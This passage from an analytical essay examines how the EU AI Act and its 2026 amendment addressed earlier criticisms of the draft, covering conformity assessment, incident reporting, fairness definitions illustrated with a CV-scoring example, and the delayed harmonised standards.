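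The 2026 amendment left those parts of Article 43 unchanged and rewrote the paragraph on regulated products, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some of the changes make outside assessment more thorough. A notified body that assesses a product must now also assess the provider's quality management system, and the rules on continuing surveillance, including periodic audits, also apply. Notified bodies that already work under the relevant product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A system that counts as high-risk both as part of a regulated product and because of its listed use follows the product route.

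Another change limits the need for outside assessment. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied all the relevant standards. The amended paragraph confirms that manufacturers don't have to hire a notified body "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system as a safety component". But it also keeps an older condition that a manufacturer may assess its own product only if it has applied standards or common specifications covering the AI requirements too. A toy maker that has followed every toy standard but no AI standard therefore seems to be allowed to assess its own product under the first rule but not under the second. The second rule is more specific and probably prevails, though a court may have to decide.

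The amendment therefore widened the gap between the rules for products and those for listed uses. A notified body that assesses AI in a product must examine the company behind it and return for periodic audits, while the CV firm still does its own assessment.

### Outside assessors in practice

The history of medical devices gives reason not to expect too much from notified bodies. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, made eight announced visits to the company between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice set out these facts and held that the law then in force imposed no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, although a notified body had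 to act on evidence that something was wrong. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years.

This single case of deliberate fraud shows how an outside assessment can fail even when the assessor does what the law requires, though not how often notified bodies miss problems. A visit announced in advance and confined to selected documents tests whether the company can present itself well. An assessor who read only the provider's own test reports on a CV scorer would be in much the same position.

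Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and sex bias, and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13.

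The low numbers don't prove the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Nearly all the audits the students found reported results that passed the usual rule-of-thumb test for discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

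New York's experience suggests that a legal duty to hire an auditor is not enough, because employers still controlled whether an audit took place and whether anyone saw it. Of the proposals for the EU, ad hoc audits come closest to solving this, provided that a public authority picks both the company and the auditor and doesn't announce the visit. The AI Office's new power to appoint outside auditors is a small step in that direction, but it doesn't cover a CV-scoring tool that a small firm builds on another company's model.

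## Whether the requirements can be checked, and what the law changed

Whoever assesses the CV scorer, whether the firm itself or an outsider, needs definite requirements to check it against. Most of Mökander and colleagues' complaints about the draft rest on this premise. If nobody can meet a requirement, assessors must either fail every product or stop taking the wording seriously, and if a requirement could mean almost anything, every product passes.

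The premise has limits. Accountants certify that a company's books give a "true and fair view", and judges decide whether a driver took reasonable care, although neither phrase contains a measurement. But accountants and judges can draw on long practice, while AI assessors have almost none, and under internal control the provider is the first to decide what a vague word means. The premise is therefore strongest for systems like the CV scorer.

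### Data "free of errors"

The first gap is the draft's "level of abstraction", or how far its wording is from anything a developer can measure. Draft Article 10 said that training and test data must be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A file of 200,000 old job applications will contain misspelt employer names and wrong dates, so no firm could honestly declare it free of errors. Mökander and colleagues feared that firms would treat such a rule as a formality, and asked for industry standards and metrics.

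The draft's introductory text already set a milder standard, that data should be sufficiently free of errors in view of the system's purpose. Lawmakers moved that idea into the binding article. Under the Act, data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose.

A provider can now meet the rule but can't easily tell whether it has, though the gap between what the law requires and what can be checked is narrower than in 2021. If 1% of CVs contain wrong dates, the errors may be harmless if they are scattered at random, but harmful if they mostly turn parental leave into unexplained gaps. The Act leaves such detail to a harmonised standard on data, which the standards bodies were still writing in October 2026.

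### What the law covers

The draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included machine learning, hand-written expert systems and ordinary statistics. Mökander and colleagues objected that these have little in common beyond processing data. The Act drops the list. Its current text, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" and works with some autonomy. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The law therefore covers a program that learned from past hires what a good CV looks like, but not a filter that rejects every CV that doesn't list a driving licence. It is still hard to tell whether the definition covers some statistical tools.

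Mökander and colleagues also disliked the fixed list of high-risk uses. EU data protection authorities had warned in June 2021 of a "black-and-white effect", in which listed systems have every duty and unlisted ones almost none. Mökander and colleagues also said the list left out military AI, insurance pricing and health research. Lawmakers added the pricing of life and health insurance to the list. They kept military systems out, as the draft had, and exempted systems built solely for scientific research.

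Article 6 of the Act also leaves some classifications unclear. A provider may decide that its listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts applications by date. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as the CV scorer. The Act told the Commission to publish guidelines with examples of high-risk and non-high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date.

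The exemption softens the black-and-white effect by adding another self-assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis with other campaign groups, notes that the 2026 amendment kept the duty to register these exemptions in the public database but reduced the information providers must give. A researcher who suspects a firm has wrongly exempted itself will have less information to check.

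The amendment also moved machinery to the group of products that the Act regulates mainly through sector rules. AlgorithmWatch objects that machinery law deals with physical injury and may not cover software that sets a warehouse worker's pace. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited.

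The biggest addition is a set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The draft sorted systems by intended purpose, which works badly for a model that can write poems, code or references for job applicants. The Act requires developers of these models to document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps.

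That criterion is definite enough for an auditor, but not necessarily easy to apply. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, objects in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that only a few leading developers can say with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. The other duties lack a comparable measure. The Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's researchers, and pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't carry a presumption of conformity. Enforcement is nevertheless beginning. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

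### Subliminal techniques, causal links and old systems

Under "conceptual precision", Mökander and colleagues list phrases they found too vague to apply. One example is the draft's ban on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" that distort behaviour and may cause harm. They argued that digital products influence people all the time, so the law had to specify which distortions it covered.

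Article 5 of the Act is longer and somewhat clearer. It also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. An assessor now has a series of questions to ask, although "appreciably" and "significant" still require judgement. The 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems designed to generate intimate images of people without their consent. This ban is much easier to apply, and even Raposo, who dislikes most of the amendment, calls it a good rule because it deals with a specific, demonstrable problem.

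The complaint about incident reports is weaker. Mökander and colleagues say that a provider had to report a serious incident once it had established a causal link to its system, and that such links are hard to prove when harm develops slowly. But the draft also accepted "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and it required the report no later than 15 days after the provider learned of the incident. They mention the deadline in a footnote but don't mention that a likely link was enough. The draft's definition of a serious incident also covered indirect harm.

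Article 73 of the Act keeps the 15-day limit but sets shorter ones of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first. The definition of a serious incident now includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, so if the CV scorer unlawfully marks down women, its maker may have to report that as it would an injury. Lawmakers removed the draft's reference to incidents that "might have led" to harm, so the article does not require providers to report near misses, even though these are a useful source of warnings.

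The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, after the Act's August deadline. One of its examples of indirect harm is software that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. This helps with medical cases, but it is harder to say when rejecting a job applicant counts as a serious incident, because somebody must first conclude that the rejection broke the law.

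Mökander and colleagues also asked what would happen to systems already in use, which the draft exempted until they underwent "significant changes". The Act keeps the exemption, but its introductory text makes the wording clearer by equating a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed. A private company, however, could keep using an unchanged CV-scoring system for years without meeting the requirements.

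The final Act kept one vague provision almost unchanged. It lets authorities allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment for "exceptional reasons of public security" and several other purposes. Mökander and colleagues wanted a narrower clause. Lawmakers required a justified request, but also let police start using a system in an emergency and ask for permission afterwards.

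### Logs, audits and internal use

The complaints about procedure are easier to settle because several can be resolved by specifying a number. The draft required providers to keep a system's logs for an "appropriate" period, but didn't specify how long that was or who decided. Article 19 of the Act sets a minimum of six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That is a usable criterion, though perhaps a low one for hiring. A supermarket that recruits mainly before Christmas could delete one season's logs before the next begins, making it impossible to compare the two.

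Annex VII still sets no interval for notified bodies' "periodic" audits. The Act limits certificates to four years for listed uses and five for products, so a notified body could apparently meet the requirement with one audit in that time. EU medical device law, by contrast, requires an audit at least every 12 months. The amendment also replaced the promised compulsory template for the monitoring plan with a voluntary one.

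Mökander and colleagues also worried that the draft covered only AI made for the market and missed systems that companies build for themselves. This seems to be a misreading. The draft applied to systems "put into service", which it defined to include a provider's own use. A supermarket chain that wrote its own software to score CVs would have been a provider under the draft, and is one under the Act.

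### Who supervises

Mökander and colleagues found the role of the European Artificial Intelligence Board unclear and thought the Commission, as its chair, might have too much control over it. The Act turns the Board into a body of member-state representatives, lists its tasks and makes one of the member states its chair. The Irish presidency of the Council chaired the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

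The Board still mainly advises and coordinates, though it is freer than under the draft. The Commission gained more power and now supervises companies directly through the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models and, since 2026, many systems built on them. The Office is not independent of the Commission, since under Article 3 every reference to the Office means the Commission.

Mökander et al.'s other institutional worry was that member states would enforce the Act unevenly. Laura Caroli argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that member states' delay in setting up authorities was an even bigger obstacle than the late standards, because companies can comply without standards but the Act can't work without enforcers.

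### Rival definitions of fairness

The sixth gap is that requirements can conflict. Mökander and colleagues give the example of a system that makes more accurate decisions overall but discriminates against some groups, and point out that definitions of fairness can be incompatible. They wanted regulators to advise providers on how to choose.

Suppose 100 applicants with unbroken careers and 100 with career gaps apply to the supermarket, which has 100 interviews to offer. Sixty of the first group and forty of the second are qualified, and a perfectly accurate scorer picks exactly those people. This satisfies "equality of opportunity", which requires qualified people in both groups to have the same chance of an interview. But it fails "demographic parity", which requires the same share of each group to get an interview, because 60% of the first group and 40% of the second get one.

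The firm could instead interview the best 50 from each group. The shares would then be equal, but ten qualified people with unbroken careers would miss out, so a qualified applicant's chance would be 83% in that group and 100% in the other. The firm could also satisfy both definitions by interviewing 45 qualified and 5 unqualified people from the first group, and 30 qualified and 20 unqualified from the second. Each group would get 50 interviews and every qualified applicant would have a 75% chance, but 25 qualified people would lose their interviews to 25 unqualified ones. Mökander and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they call these two definitions mutually exclusive, since the firm can satisfy both if it accepts a less accurate selection.

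The Act contains no ranking of fairness measures that an assessor could use to judge a provider's choice wrong. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take suitable steps against them, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The technical documentation must record trade-offs, as the draft also required. An assessor can check that the provider made a choice and explained it.

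Lawmakers did settle one conflict between accuracy and privacy. A firm can't easily test whether its software disadvantages disabled people or an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to these groups, and EU law strictly protects such data. The Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use this data, under safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment put this permission in a new Article 4a. AlgorithmWatch accepts that testing for bias matters but fears that using sensitive data will become a normal part of building AI.

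| Gap | Main change since the draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Level of abstraction | Data must be error-free only as far as possible; no measure yet | Narrowed |
| Material scope | New definition of AI, insurance pricing added, exemption for minor uses, rules for general-purpose models | Narrowed |
| Conceptual precision | Fuller test for manipulation, clearer rule for old systems; broad emergency exception remains | Narrowed |
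| Procedural guidance | Six-month minimum for logs; no interval for audits | Closed on logs, open on audits |
| Institutional mandate | A member state chairs the Board; the AI Office is part of the Commission | Narrowed |
| Tensions between values | Sensitive data allowed for bias testing; no ranking of fairness definitions | Mostly open |

Lawmakers heard several of these complaints from others, including the data protection authorities, so the changes are not evidence that they followed the paper.

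### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the final text. The European Parliament's researchers report that the bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended deadline in August.

Part of the trouble was the same problem of detail that Mökander and colleagues had found in the draft Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The European Commission explained this a year later in a letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. This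 is very close to the verifiable baseline that Mökander and colleagues asked for, and committees that work by consensus have found such standards hard to write.

Using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, might have saved time. The Commission rejected it as a way of meeting Article 17 because the standard used a different concept of risk and had a different purpose.

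The standards bodies tried to speed up. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation (ETUC), reports that the bodies' technical board had recently taken two decisions to support the committee. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the first result came on 19 October 2026, when the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had listed EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The CV firm can now follow a standard for its internal procedures, but it still has none for its data, its accuracy or human oversight.

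By then lawmakers had postponed the duties, citing the missing standards as one reason. The rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Council gave the delay its final approval in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. These dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready.

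### Who writes the rules, and whether they ask too much

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021 that private standards bodies would end up deciding questions of fundamental rights. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took a similar complaint to the Ombudsman in 2025. It said large technology companies dominated the AI committee, and that the public could not see the committee's minutes or who its experts worked for.

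The European Commission answered that it checks every standard before giving it legal effect and that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard once the Official Journal has listed it. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public consultation. The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It said it gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for work on standards of all kinds.

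These are real controls, but the Commission rules on the objections, so Parliament has no veto. The number of experts is weak evidence of their influence, and the Commission admitted having no official figures and no access to the experts' affiliations. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called the unanswered questions significant because standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights, in a letter of April 2026 titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

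Publishing names and minutes would let outsiders see who argued for what, but it wouldn't settle who should choose between the supermarket's three interview lists. If a standard picks one definition of fairness, assessors get the firm baseline that Mökander and colleagues want, but a private committee has made a choice that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius think it shouldn't make. If the standard leaves the choice open, the provider makes it. The Act also lets the Commission write common specifications itself when standards are late or deal poorly with fundamental rights, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so. That seems a mistake for questions like this one, because voters and courts can hold the Commission to account more easily than they can a standards committee.

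Raposo argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only prolongs the uncertainty. Standards meant to work equally well in healthcare, policing and education may be almost meaningless in some of those fields. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. Complicated rules also favour companies with enough lawyers to deal with them, so in Raposo's view the rules don't protect fundamental rights any better.

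The point about sectors is good, and Mökander and colleagues had already complained that the draft gave no sector-specific guidance. But most of this evidence shows that the requirements are unclear, not that they are excessive. A small firm that doesn't know how to test its CV scorer for bias needs a usable test, and weakening the duty to look for bias wouldn't provide one. The extra time also has some value, since the first standard came out during it.

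AlgorithmWatch replies that employers, schools and public services already use AI, so each month of delay leaves the people these systems assess without the Act's safeguards. Caroli's point that standards are voluntary also counts against waiting, because the CV firm could document its tests and explain its choices without one. But it would then lack the presumption of conformity, and a small firm may reasonably hesitate to spend money on a method that an authority could later reject.
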